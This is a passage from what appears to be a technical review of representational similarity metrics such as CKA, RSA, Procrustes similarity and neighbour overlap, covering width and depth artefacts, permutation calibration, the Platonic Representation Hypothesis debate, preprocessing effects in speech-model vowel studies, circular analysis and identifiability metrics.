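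Real scores fall short of 1, and then the metrics have more room to differ. Let $s_1, s_2,\dots$ be the singular values of $X^\top Y$. CKA and a Procrustes similarity $P$ are

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},\qquad P=\frac{\sum_i s_i}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}$$

If both clouds have size 1, the squared Procrustes distance is $2-2P$. CKA squares the singular values and $P$ does not, which *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) gives as the reason CKA is more sensitive to high-variance directions. When one direction changes, CKA depends on the square of its variance and $P$ on the variance itself. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) makes a similar comparison and reports that Procrustes distance tracked differences in networks' behaviour consistently well.

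If CKA is exactly 1, the two clouds have the same shape, so $P$ is also 1. A CKA close enough to 1 guarantees a high $P$, but how close it has to be depends on the number of directions in which the activations vary. Suppose two networks share one direction with variance 10.

- If each network also has one direction of variance 1, unrelated to anything in the other network, CKA is 100/101, or 0.99, and $P$ is 10/11, or 0.91.
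- If each network instead has 100 unrelated directions of variance 0.1, CKA is still 0.99, but $P$ is 10/20, or 0.50.

If the representations vary along only a few directions, a researcher who finds a CKA of 0.99 can predict that Procrustes similarity will also be high, so measuring it adds almost no evidence. Procrustes similarity is worth measuring when there are many low-variance directions, because it could still be low despite the high CKA. A high value would then rule out the possibility that the networks match only in the directions where they vary most.

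RSA and CKA can disagree for the same reason. *Back into Plato's Cave* compares vision models with language models on photographs and their long captions. CKA between a vision model and a language model was 83–92% of its value between two vision models, but for RSA the figure was only 51–58%. Three directions carried 80% of CKA's weight, and the vision and language models were similar along those directions. RSA uses the rank order of all the distances, so differences in finer detail also lowered its score.

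### Differences outside the representations

Agreement among these metrics says nothing about properties that leave the activations unchanged. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves this for a practical question, namely whether two tasks would train a network's output layer in similar ways. The proof covers every metric that uses only activations, including RSA, CKA and SVCCA. (SVCCA keeps the main directions of each space and then measures how well linear combinations of them correlate.)

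For one training example, the update to the output weights is the product of the activations $a$ and the error $e$, which is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. The inner product of two updates is therefore

$$\langle g,g'\rangle=(a\cdot a')(e\cdot e')$$

Sweeney's measure, Fisher alignment, averages the square of this over pairs of examples and rescales the average so that a task has an alignment of 1 with itself.

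Suppose an output layer has the labels cat, dog, car and bus. In one task, the network classifies images using only the labels cat and dog, and in another it classifies the same images using only car and bus. The network and images are the same in both tasks, so the activations are too, and RSA, CKA and SVCCA are all 1. But an error on the animal task might be (−0.3, 0.3, 0, 0) and one on the vehicle task (0, 0, −0.4, 0.4). These errors update entirely different weights, and their inner product is zero, so Fisher alignment is zero.

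The proof assumes tasks that share an output layer but have no labels in common. Sweeney found a less extreme case in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. He kept the text before the answer fixed, which made the activations identical, and varied the word that stood for each label. Activation similarity then picked the best source of training data 20% of the time, no better than chance, while an estimate of Fisher alignment did so 66.7% of the time. On a vision model, CKA had a correlation of 0.43 with Fisher alignment, and Sweeney does not conclude that CKA is uninformative in general.

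Some false claims pass every activation-based metric, which in the Eckhardt–Lee model means they have a difficulty of 1. For example, if two tasks produce identical activations, every such metric passes the claim that the tasks would train the output layer alike, whether or not it is true. Adding another metric of this kind would not help detect the error.

### Convergence and the size of networks

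The most closely studied case of agreement among geometric metrics is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks represent the world more alike as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. They reasoned that images and text both come from the same world, so networks that model either well should arrive at the same underlying structure. As evidence, they showed that more capable language models had higher neighbour overlap with vision models.

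They had seen only a very weak trend with CKA, even "when comparing models within their own modality", as quoted in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026). When Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with more metrics, CKA, Procrustes similarity and SVCCA all rose with capability. The two findings are compatible, since a trend can be consistent without being steep. But more capable networks also tend to be wider and deeper, and both properties can raise the scores of unrelated networks, so the increases don't necessarily confirm the neighbour result.

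**Width.** Let $X$ and $Y$ be independent noise with $d_x$ and $d_y$ columns of variance 1. Each entry of their cross-covariance matrix $C=X^\top Y/(n-1)$ averages zero, but its square averages $1/(n-1)$. Squares cannot cancel, and there are $d_xd_y$ of them, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|C\|_F^2=\frac{d_xd_y}{n-1}$$

This is the numerator of CKA, up to a constant. Dividing by the other terms in CKA gives a null baseline that grows roughly as $d/n$ when both networks have width $d$. Shi and colleagues give the exact average for any two sets of activations when the inputs of one are shuffled at random:

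$$\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{R_XR_Y}}{n-1},\qquad R=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K_X$ or $K_Y$, and $R$ is the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. For noise that varies equally in $d$ directions, the baseline is about $d/(n+d)$. With $n = 1{,}024$ inputs, this is 0.11 for a width of 128, 0.5 for a width of 1,024 and 0.8 for a width of 4,096.

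Random points in a space with very many dimensions are all about equally far apart, so two sets of them look alike even if they are unrelated. The same effect inflates scores when two representations really are similar. For example, Gröger and colleagues prove that if two representations have a true CKA of 0.25, the CKA computed from a fixed number of inputs approaches 1 as the width increases.

Trained networks concentrate their variance in fewer directions than noise does, so their baselines are lower for a given width, but the baselines still depend on width. In two families of vision models tested on the same 1,024 images, the correction that Gröger and colleagues applied to CKA correlated at 0.88 with the total width of the pair being compared.

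Procrustes similarity has a similar problem, but RSA does not, even though it uses the same distances. RSA correlates the distances, which removes their average, so its baseline stays near zero even though the distances are all large and nearly equal. Two metrics can therefore be computed from the same quantities without sharing this artefact.

**Depth.** Researchers usually don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each offer 144 pairs, while networks with 24 and 80 layers offer 1,920. If the networks are unrelated and chance scores have a mean of $\mu$ and a spread of $\sigma$, the expected maximum over $M$ pairs satisfies

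$$\mathbb{E}\,[\max]\le\mu+c\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant $c$. Going from 144 pairs to 1,920 raises the last term by 23%. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so in practice the search covers fewer distinct comparisons than $M$. But in a simulation with pure noise, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest CKA was still clearly greater for networks of 128 layers than for networks of two.

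### Permutation calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together by finding out how high the reported score would be if the two networks' inputs had nothing to do with each other:

1. Compute the metric for every pair of layers and keep the highest value, $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image goes with a random caption, using the same shuffle in every layer.
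3. Recompute the metric for every pair of layers and again keep the highest value.
4. Repeat the shuffle several hundred times. Pool all the maxima, including $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$, and find the threshold $\tau$ that about 95% of them do not exceed.
5. Rescale the original score:

$$T_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T_{\mathrm{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Shuffling breaks the match between images and captions but leaves each network's width, depth and internal distances unchanged. The calibration sets any score at or below the threshold to zero and keeps a perfect score at 1. With a threshold of 0.50, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20. The calibration has to include the search for the best layers, because in the simulation, correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still favoured deeper networks.

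The procedure assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several photographs of one building, the researcher has to keep each group intact when shuffling.

Gröger and colleagues applied the calibration to the original test set of 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. They paired each of 12 language models from three families with each of 17 vision models from five families, making 204 pairs. For each metric, they calculated the correlation between its score and the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

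The table includes three metrics not mentioned earlier. Gaussian CKA replaces inner products with a similarity that decays with distance. The RV coefficient is an older statistic for comparing two tables of data. CKNNA is a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are neighbours in both spaces.

| Metric | Model pairs | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
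| Gaussian CKA | 204 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Procrustes similarity | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| RV coefficient | 48 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, 10 neighbours | 204 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Before calibration, all seven metrics support the hypothesis about equally well. Afterwards, the global metrics lose roughly half to two-thirds of their correlation with capability, while the neighbour-based ones lose almost none. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the overall arrangement, a claim they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They found the same pattern when comparing language models with video models.

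The table's seven rows are not separate pieces of evidence. On centred data the RV coefficient is identical to linear CKA, as Gröger and colleagues note. Their rows differ only because the RV coefficient, like the other slower metrics, was run on a subset of 48 pairs, with vision models from a single family. That change of models alone lowered the calibrated correlation from 0.45 to 0.31, so Procrustes similarity should be compared with the RV coefficient rather than with linear CKA. Neighbour overlap and CKNNA start from the same lists of neighbours, so a flaw in those lists would affect both.

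After calibration, all 204 pairs of networks still scored significantly above chance on both kinds of metric, so the global similarity remained. But calibration weakened the evidence that this similarity grows with capability.

Gröger and colleagues found a starker artefact when they made the similarity in Gaussian CKA decay very quickly with distance. Raw scores were close to 1, but calibrated scores were about zero. With such a fast decay, each input is similar only to itself, so every network produces nearly the same similarity table, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Any two networks therefore get an almost perfect CKA score.

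### Whether global convergence was only an artefact

Shi and colleagues argue that calibration can remove a real trend as well as a false one. The threshold $\tau$ tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest baseline, which may not be the pair with the highest score. Suppose one pair has a CKA of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.1, and another has a CKA of 0.4 and a baseline of 0.4. The reported maximum is 0.5, from the first pair, but the second pair raises the threshold to about 0.4, so the calibrated score is 0.17. If the researcher had chosen the first pair in advance, the calibrated score would have been about 0.44.

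If the highest baseline rises faster with network size than the highest score does, this can turn an upward trend into a downward one. Shi and colleagues tested four families of language models and measured the rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over vision models:

| Language models | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
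| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The raw score rose faster than the baseline only in the Pythia family, which kept its trend. When Shi and colleagues chose a layer in advance, at either the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

This is a serious objection to comparing calibrated maxima across networks of different sizes, though not to using calibration to test whether two networks are similar at all. The evidence for it has gaps. Two of the four families have only three sizes, too few for a trend to be statistically significant. Shi and colleagues also predicted that LLaMA-1 would keep its upward trend if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but the trend again reversed, to −0.88. So a mismatch between the best layer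 and the layer that sets the threshold cannot be the whole explanation.

The two groups' results for a corrected version of CKA are also hard to reconcile. This version has a baseline of zero for every pair of layers, so calibration should barely change it. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed its trends by 0.06 or less, but in Gröger and colleagues' data, calibration reduced its correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01. The groups measured the trend differently, one within families and the other across all models, but it isn't clear that this would produce such a large gap.

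*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) disputes Gröger and colleagues' conclusion on different grounds. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. If one shows convergence and the other does not, either difference could be the reason. The paper tries to separate these two explanations with a metric that is global but ignores exact distances.

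Their metric uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of $n-1$ links that connects all $n$ inputs with the smallest total length. They computed the tree in each network and counted the share of links that appeared in both. On the same 1,024 inputs and 204 pairs, with the same calibration, the overlap between trees generally rose with capability. They then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depends on how well the two networks agree about its length:

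$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X-\log d_Y|}{t}\right)$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the rescaled distances and $t$ is the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.1, a link whose lengths differ by 10% gets a weight of 0.39. The scores fell to 39% of their original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. A stricter tolerance has to lower the score, so the more informative finding is that the rise with capability also flattened, by similar amounts for both. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on the distances.

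The tree metric is less independent of neighbour overlap than it appears. The two had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. Shi and colleagues point out that this is partly because the tree always includes the link between each input and its nearest neighbour. One way to build the tree is to go through all possible links from shortest to longest and add each one that joins two unconnected groups. An input's link to its nearest neighbour is its shortest, so the input is still unconnected when the process reaches that link, and the link is added.

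Nearest-neighbour links must make up at least half of any such tree. In the networks Shi and colleagues examined, these links made up about 85% of each tree and 88% of the links two trees shared. The remaining links overlapped more than chance in at least 93% of model pairs, so the models share some structure beyond nearest neighbours. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this shared structure grows with model size, as global convergence would require.

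### Neighbours in larger samples

Most of the surviving evidence for convergence therefore depends on neighbour overlap among 1,024 inputs. An input's ten nearest neighbours are then its closest 1% or so, and they may not be very close. The nearest match for a photograph of a car could be any other vehicle, because the set contains nothing better. A vision model and a language model would then both rank that vehicle as the nearest neighbour.

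*Back into Plato's Cave* tests how the overlap between two models' nearest neighbours changes as the set of inputs grows. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 image–caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. That is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million, but about 99% of the two models' neighbours now differed. For example, the nearest neighbour of a car might be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in the language model. Pairs of models of the same kind kept an overlap of between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets, so adding inputs does not always cause such a fall.

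The trend with capability also depended on the number of neighbours. With a million inputs and ten neighbours, more capable language models no longer matched the vision model better. When the number of neighbours was 1% of the inputs, the overlap stayed stable and the trend returned.

Shi and colleagues interpret the fall partly as a change of scale. In a larger set, the ten nearest neighbours are closer to the input, so the metric measures finer distinctions. In their own tests, the typical overlap between vision and language models similarly fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. The two papers are compatible on this point. At a coarse scale, vision and language models group inputs similarly, and more so when the language model is more capable. At a fine scale, the similarity is slight, and there is no good evidence that it increases with capability.

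*Back into Plato's Cave* argues that the local and global metrics in Gröger and colleagues' table were both picking up the same coarse categories. If so, the contrast between the two kinds is less sharp than their names suggest. Even the coarse trend may be levelling off, as recent language models with better scores on reasoning tests matched vision models less well than the earlier trend predicted. The trend also depends on how activations are processed. For the BLOOMZ models, Shi and colleagues found that the middle-layer trends for both CKA and neighbour overlap reversed when they stopped clipping extreme activations.

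### The same distances with different neurons

Two networks can have the same distances between all their inputs and still represent those inputs differently in individual neurons. For example, if a layer has two neurons whose activations are (1, 0) for one digit and (0, 1) for another, each neuron responds to a single digit. Rotating the space by 45 degrees changes the activations to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons now respond to both digits, but the distance between the two inputs does not change. RSA, CKA, Procrustes distance and neighbour overlap are all unaffected by rotations, so none of them can distinguish the two layers.

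Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, produced such a difference by training. They taught 40 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and gave half of them an extra objective that pushed neurons to specialise in particular digits. Both kinds of network were about 98.5% accurate. To compare how the neurons were organised, the researchers represented each neuron as a point, using its responses to the inputs as coordinates, and measured how well the distances among neurons matched between networks. This compares the columns of the activation table, whereas the usual metrics compare its rows.

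| Similarity to the ordinary networks | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Organisation of neurons | 0.958 | 0.502 |

On all of the first three metrics, the specialised networks are as similar to the ordinary ones as the ordinary ones are to each other. This correctly describes how the networks arrange inputs, but taking it to mean that they work in the same way would be false convergence.

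The drop in the last row is expected because the extra objective was designed to cause it. The differences that the researchers had not trained for directly matter more. In one layer, neurons that preferred the same digit were more strongly connected to each other (0.50, up from 0.28). The specialised networks also did slightly worse on heavily blurred images, classifying 28% correctly compared with 32%.

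Bertram and colleagues found a similar insensitivity in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex. Groups of neurons drawn from a few clusters scored about as well on RSA and CKA as groups spread across the whole population. Classifying stimuli by their nearest neighbours did sometimes distinguish the groups, and in one dataset accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.20 for the clustered neurons.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give a reason to expect such differences to be limited in some networks. They prove that if two networks match up to a linear map and a shift in two successive layers, then each neuron whose nonlinearity affects the next layer must have a counterpart in the other network. The common ReLU neuron, for example, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. This puts a kink in its response, and a linear map cannot remove the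 kink or move it to a different combination of neurons. The guaranteed share of matching neurons is at least

$$\frac{m}{d}$$

where $d$ is the width of the layer and $m$ is the smallest number of such neurons that can solve the task. If a task needs 90 of a layer's 100 neurons, at least 90% of them must match, and a metric that ignores individual neurons would miss little. If it needs only 20, the other 80 may be organised differently. Recognising handwritten digits is an easy task, so the guarantee may cover few of the neurons in Bertram and colleagues' networks. For large language models, nobody knows how close $m$ is to $d$.

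## Metrics that share inputs, preprocessing and assumptions

Before computing a metric, a researcher has to choose the inputs, decide which of them to discard or group together, and pick a layer. Let $c$ stand for all these choices. They produce two tables of activations, $X_c$ and $Y_c$, and every geometric metric is a function of those tables:

$$m_1=f_1(X_c,Y_c),\qquad m_2=f_2(X_c,Y_c),\qquad\dots$$

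Comparing $m_1$ with $m_2$ shows how two formulas treat the same tables, but gives no information about the tables that other choices would have produced. Two networks might score as similar on all the metrics for photographs of animals and as dissimilar on all of them for satellite images. A researcher who used only the animal photographs would see perfect agreement among the metrics.

Agreement between metrics can't show that their shared inputs or preprocessing were well chosen, although disagreement can sometimes reveal a bad choice. For example, if a few inputs have extreme activations, CKA may change much more than neighbour overlap does.

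In their study of vowel acoustics, Khaous and Wisniewski measured how much these earlier choices matter.

### Vowels as a test case

Speakers produce different vowels by moving the tongue, which changes the resonances of the vocal tract. The two lowest resonances, called formants, give each vowel a position on a plane. Phoneticians have mapped these positions since the 1950s and can calculate them directly from a recording.

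Khaous and Wisniewski used recordings in 15 languages, which have between 5 (Spanish) and 28 (English) vowel categories. For each network, they averaged the activations over each spoken vowel and then over all instances of the same category. They used RSA to compare the distances between these category averages with the distances between the categories on the formant plane.

Eight pre-trained speech and audio models had a median score of 0.900, compared with 0.854 for three hand-designed summaries of the sound spectrum. Training on large amounts of audio therefore seemed to give an advantage of about 0.047. The study covered 27 representations, including nine networks with random weights, which had a median score of 0.502.

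CKA and Procrustes also put the pre-trained models ahead, and all three metrics ranked the 27 representations in nearly the same order. The table gives the rank correlations between the metrics.

| Metrics compared | All 27 representations | 16 without the controls | The same 16, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and CKA | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.856 |
| RSA and Procrustes | 0.967 | 0.909 | 0.635 |
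| CKA and Procrustes | 0.944 | 0.779 | 0.785 |

Much of the agreement in the first column comes from easy comparisons, since every metric can distinguish a trained speech model from a random network. The second column excludes the random networks and an image model used as another control. Agreement is lower in that column, which is more relevant to anyone choosing between trained models.

### How the choice of vowels changes the result

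An analyst must also choose which vowels to compare. Khaous and Wisniewski drew 500 random sets of English vowels at each of several sizes. For each set, they measured the gap between HuBERT, a pre-trained speech model, and one of the spectral summaries. The average gap barely changed with the number of vowels, but the gap for each set depended heavily on which vowels it contained. Two analysts who each picked five vowels would report gaps that differed by 0.146 on average, while the gap they were trying to measure was 0.0545.

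With five vowels, the gaps had a standard deviation of 0.144. If they were roughly normally distributed, the spectral summary would rank ahead of HuBERT in about a third of the sets. With 20 vowels, the standard deviation was 0.023, and such reversals would be rare.

Khaous and Wisniewski repeated the calculation using only sets of five English vowels whose spread on the formant plane resembled that of a real language, since nobody would choose the vowels at random. This reduced the standard deviation by about a fifth. Four statistics describing how well a set covers the plane explained only a tenth of the variation in the gap. A paper would therefore have to list its vowels individually for readers to judge the choice.

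Merging similar vowels, which reduced the 28 English categories to 12, had a less obvious effect. Every representation scored higher, but the six weakest gained 0.12 on average and the six strongest only 0.03. A strong speech model's lead over random networks fell from 0.317 to 0.224. Both sets are defensible, because linguists disagree about whether, for example, a diphthong is one vowel or two.

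Researchers also often discard very short vowels, whose formants are hard to measure. Polish was the only language in which the spectral summary beat HuBERT. The summary's lead was 0.047 when Khaous and Wisniewski kept every vowel, and 0.002 when they discarded those shorter than 100 milliseconds. They had expected to be able to predict such effects by checking which vowels the rule removed most often, but the correlation between that measure and the actual effect was only 0.12 across the 15 languages.

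Model rankings were more stable than the gaps between models. The next table compares how stable the English ranking was under a change of vowels and under a change of metric.

| Change | All 27 representations | 16 without the controls |
|---|---|---|
| A different set of 20 vowels | 0.969 | 0.921 |
| A different set of 14 vowels | 0.926 | 0.838 |
| A different set of 5 vowels | 0.539 | 0.313 |
| Procrustes instead of RSA | 0.872 | 0.635 |

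Changing the vowel set disturbed the ranking less than switching metrics did when the set had 14 or more vowels. The disturbance was far larger with five vowels, which is all Spanish has. Rankings of languages by how much pre-training helped were unreliable throughout. Changing either the duration rule or the distance measure produced rankings that correlated with the originals at only about 0.5.

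The title *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* is fair as a claim about the size of a gap but too strong as a claim about the order of the models. The largest effect comes from English alone, the only language with enough vowels for the experiment. Khaous and Wisniewski drew the vowel sets with RSA as their metric, so the results do not show how much CKA and Procrustes would have changed along with it.

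### Preprocessing errors that survive a check

A fault in Khaous and Wisniewski's preprocessing nearly produced false convergence. For some networks, the smallest distances between vowels were around one millionth. The software stored activations in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding errors determined the order of these distances, and RSA depends entirely on that order. When they recomputed the distances in double precision, one score rose from 0.794 to 0.891, though the scores they reported changed by at most 0.007.

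The fault came to light because the same value appeared as 0.3280 in one table and 0.3298 in another. Repeating both calculations in single precision would have produced the same wrong number twice, so the obvious check of using the same settings for both could have missed the fault.

The acoustic reference has a similar weakness. Estimates computed separately from two halves of the recordings agreed almost perfectly, with a median reliability of 0.997. But if the software consistently mislabeled one resonance as another, the same error would appear in both halves.

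### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Inputs can also make networks look alike when they have learned nothing in common. Two photographs with similar pixels will usually produce similar activations in the first layers of any network, even one with random weights. Much the same pairs of photographs will therefore produce similar activations in two random networks.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues showed this with 20 small images in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022). They made two random networks by adding large random numbers to an image classifier's weights. In the first layer, the random networks had a CKA of 0.99 with each other, while the original classifier and a version trained further on similar images had a CKA of only 0.95.

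Their correction starts from the table of similarities between the raw inputs, $K^0$. It subtracts as much of this table as possible from each network's own table:

$$\tilde K_X=K_X-\hat\alpha K^0$$

where $\hat\alpha$ is the multiple that leaves the smallest remainder. CKA between the corrected tables was 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained ones.

RSA had the same problem. Cui and colleagues tested whether each metric could distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the first of eight blocks of layers, RSA distinguished 18% or 88% of the trained pairs, depending on how they had made the random networks, and all of them after correction. From the fifth block onwards, neither metric distinguished more than 4% of the pairs, with or without the correction, so the correction mainly helps in early layers. It may also remove real similarity if both networks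 learned to preserve some feature of the pixels.

Permutation calibration would not solve this problem. Shuffling the inputs breaks the link between the pixels the two networks receive, so the baseline stays low and the similarity inherited from the inputs counts as real.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It notes that attribution methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Agreement between methods from different families would be weak support for a claim if the methods also agreed about an untrained network.

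*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared 64 trained vision models on 23 image datasets. Linear CKA, Gaussian CKA and RSA largely agreed about which models were similar on average. But the similarity of a given pair could change considerably between datasets, especially if its average was moderate. Similarities among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, carried over to new datasets better than those among models trained on labels or captions.

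The same seems true of language models. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compared 23 of them and found relatively low agreement between CKA scores computed on mathematics problems and those computed on Wikipedia text.

Researchers do have a good reason to give every metric the same inputs. If they computed RSA on images of animals and CKA on satellite images, they could not tell whether a disagreement came from the metrics or the images. But a comparison on one dataset cannot show whether the result depends on that dataset. To test that, researchers need to keep the metric fixed and change the inputs. They can test both effects in one experiment by running every combination of metric and inputs.

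Another reply is to narrow the claim. Researchers don't need a second dataset to show that two networks arrange these 1,024 images alike. But most papers are meant to support conclusions about the networks themselves, so the choice of images is part of the evidence for those conclusions.

### Circular analysis

Researchers often report each network's result at its best layer. This favours HuBERT, which has 25 layers to choose from, over a spectral summary, which has one, just as it favours deep networks over shallow ones. Khaous and Wisniewski estimated that choosing the best layer accounted for 46% of the typical margin between the pre-trained models and the spectral summaries.

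They found a larger effect on computer-generated images of simple shapes, where the correct arrangement is known exactly. The image classifier ResNet-50 scored 0.731 at its best layer, and the raw pixels scored 0.693. When they compared all the trained models at the same relative depth, ResNet-50 fell to 0.605, below the pixels. That comparison may be unfair to a network whose useful layers lie elsewhere, so they present it as a way to estimate the advantage of choosing the best layer, not to remove it.

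Choosing a layer by its score and then reporting that score is circular analysis, which means using the same data to select something and to test it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, showed how badly this can go wrong. They used brain scans of people who looked at pictures and judged either whether the object was alive or whether it was pleasant. Using all the scans, they selected the voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) whose activity differed between any two conditions, then trained a classifier on half of the scans and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the type of judgement with more than 90% accuracy.

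The test was not independent because the researchers had used all the scans to select the voxels, even though they had not trained the classifier on the second half. When they repeated the analysis on random numbers, accuracy was just as high. When they selected voxels without using the test scans, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, the classifier could no longer identify the judgement, and its accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%.

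Circular analysis can also distort a real finding. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They located it by looking for voxels that responded more to A than to D. This favoured voxels in which noise had raised the response to A, and in 20 of 100 runs the region seemed to respond significantly more to A than to B. They also found at least one circular analysis in 42% of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, although they did not think all of these papers' main claims were wrong.

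A small calculation shows why circular selection makes later metrics agree. Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads has any effect on some behaviour. A researcher estimates each head's effect from a sample of sentences, and the estimates vary independently around zero with a standard error of 1. The ten highest estimates will average about 1.9. The average for ten heads chosen in advance would have a standard error of 0.32, and by that measure the selected heads appear to have an effect about six standard errors above zero.

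The researcher then scores the same ten heads on the same sentences with a second metric. If the two metrics' errors have a correlation of $r$ across heads, and the second metric's errors also have a standard error of 1, its expected average is

$$1.9\,r$$

With a correlation of 0.8, the second metric's average is 1.5, almost five standard errors above zero. A third or fourth metric with similar errors would seem to confirm the result again, but all of them would average about zero on new sentences. Only metrics whose errors are unrelated to the first metric's would not be misleading on the original sentences.

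*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that a component's measured effect varies greatly from one input to the next, and that small changes to the data or the settings of a circuit search led to very different circuits.

Grouping can be circular too. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who split neurons by their activity before a treatment and find that the quiet ones became more active. Chance could explain this, because a neuron that happened to be unusually quiet in one measurement tends to be closer to its average in the next.

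The simplest remedy is to select components on one set of inputs and test them on another. Researchers with little data can use cross-validation, which splits the data repeatedly, but they must repeat the selection for every split. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also allow selection and testing on the same data if the selection cannot bias the result, though this is easy to misjudge. For example, selecting voxels by their total response to conditions A and B can bias a test of the difference between them. If there are fewer measurements of B, its average is noisier, so the selected voxels will tend to be ones whose response to B is overestimated.

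Testing on new inputs only protects against errors that differ between the original inputs and the new ones. If a researcher finds the IOI circuit on some sentences and tests it on others from the same 15 templates, chance effects will disappear, but any regularity in the templates can still affect the result.

### Assumptions that more data cannot correct

Metrics also rely on assumptions about what they measure. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) examines these assumptions in metrics of identifiability, which is whether a network's internal representation recovers the separate factors behind its inputs. In images of a single object, the factors might be its size and brightness. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called codes. Researchers generate the images, so they know the true factors and can compare them with the codes.

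Joshi and colleagues concentrated on three metrics:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different code, choosing the pairs that give the highest correlations, and averages the absolute values. It assumes that the factors are uncorrelated and that a single code is enough to represent each one.
- $R^2$ measures how much of the variation in the factors a predictor can explain using all the codes together. It does not penalise codes that mix several factors, as long as the predictor can separate them again.
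- DCI-D trains a similar predictor and measures whether each code is important for only one factor. Factors that the predictor cannot recover at all get no weight.

When an assumption is false, a metric can give a high score to a bad representation. Suppose that size and brightness have a correlation of $\rho$ and equal variance, and that a network has two codes, both equal to size plus brightness. The network cannot tell a large, dim object from a small, bright one. From the formula that Joshi and colleagues derive, each code's correlation with each factor is

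$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.9, the correlation between each code and each factor is 0.97, and so is MCC. $R^2$ is the square of that correlation, 0.95. Both scores suggest that the network has recovered both factors, but it has not. More images would not fix this, because 0.97 is the true correlation. DCI-D would be zero, since each code is equally important for both factors.

Other cases produce different combinations of errors:

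| Case | MCC | $R^2$ | DCI-D | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both codes are the sum of two correlated factors | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0 | Fail |
| Nine of ten independent factors are missing | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | Fail |
| The only missing factor is redundant | 1 | Below 1 | Below 1 | Pass |

In the second case, MCC scores only the factor that has a code, and DCI-D gives the nine missing factors no weight. Joshi and colleagues prove that DCI-D approaches 1 here as the sample grows, though their descriptions of its behaviour in their finite samples are inconsistent. In the third case, the factors might include the current, resistance and voltage of a circuit. Voltage is current times resistance, so a network that leaves it out loses no information, but the omission still lowers $R^2$ and DCI-D. MCC correctly stays the same, but only because it ignores every missing factor.

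Any two of these metrics can both be wrong while the third is right. Using all three is better than using one, but a majority vote would be wrong in every row of the table. A researcher would do better to find out whether the factors are correlated or redundant, and then rely on the metric whose assumptions hold.

More data does remove false positives that come from small samples. In one test, random codes scored 0.83 on MCC when there were half as many codes as samples, although they contained no information about the factors. The score falls towards zero as the sample grows.

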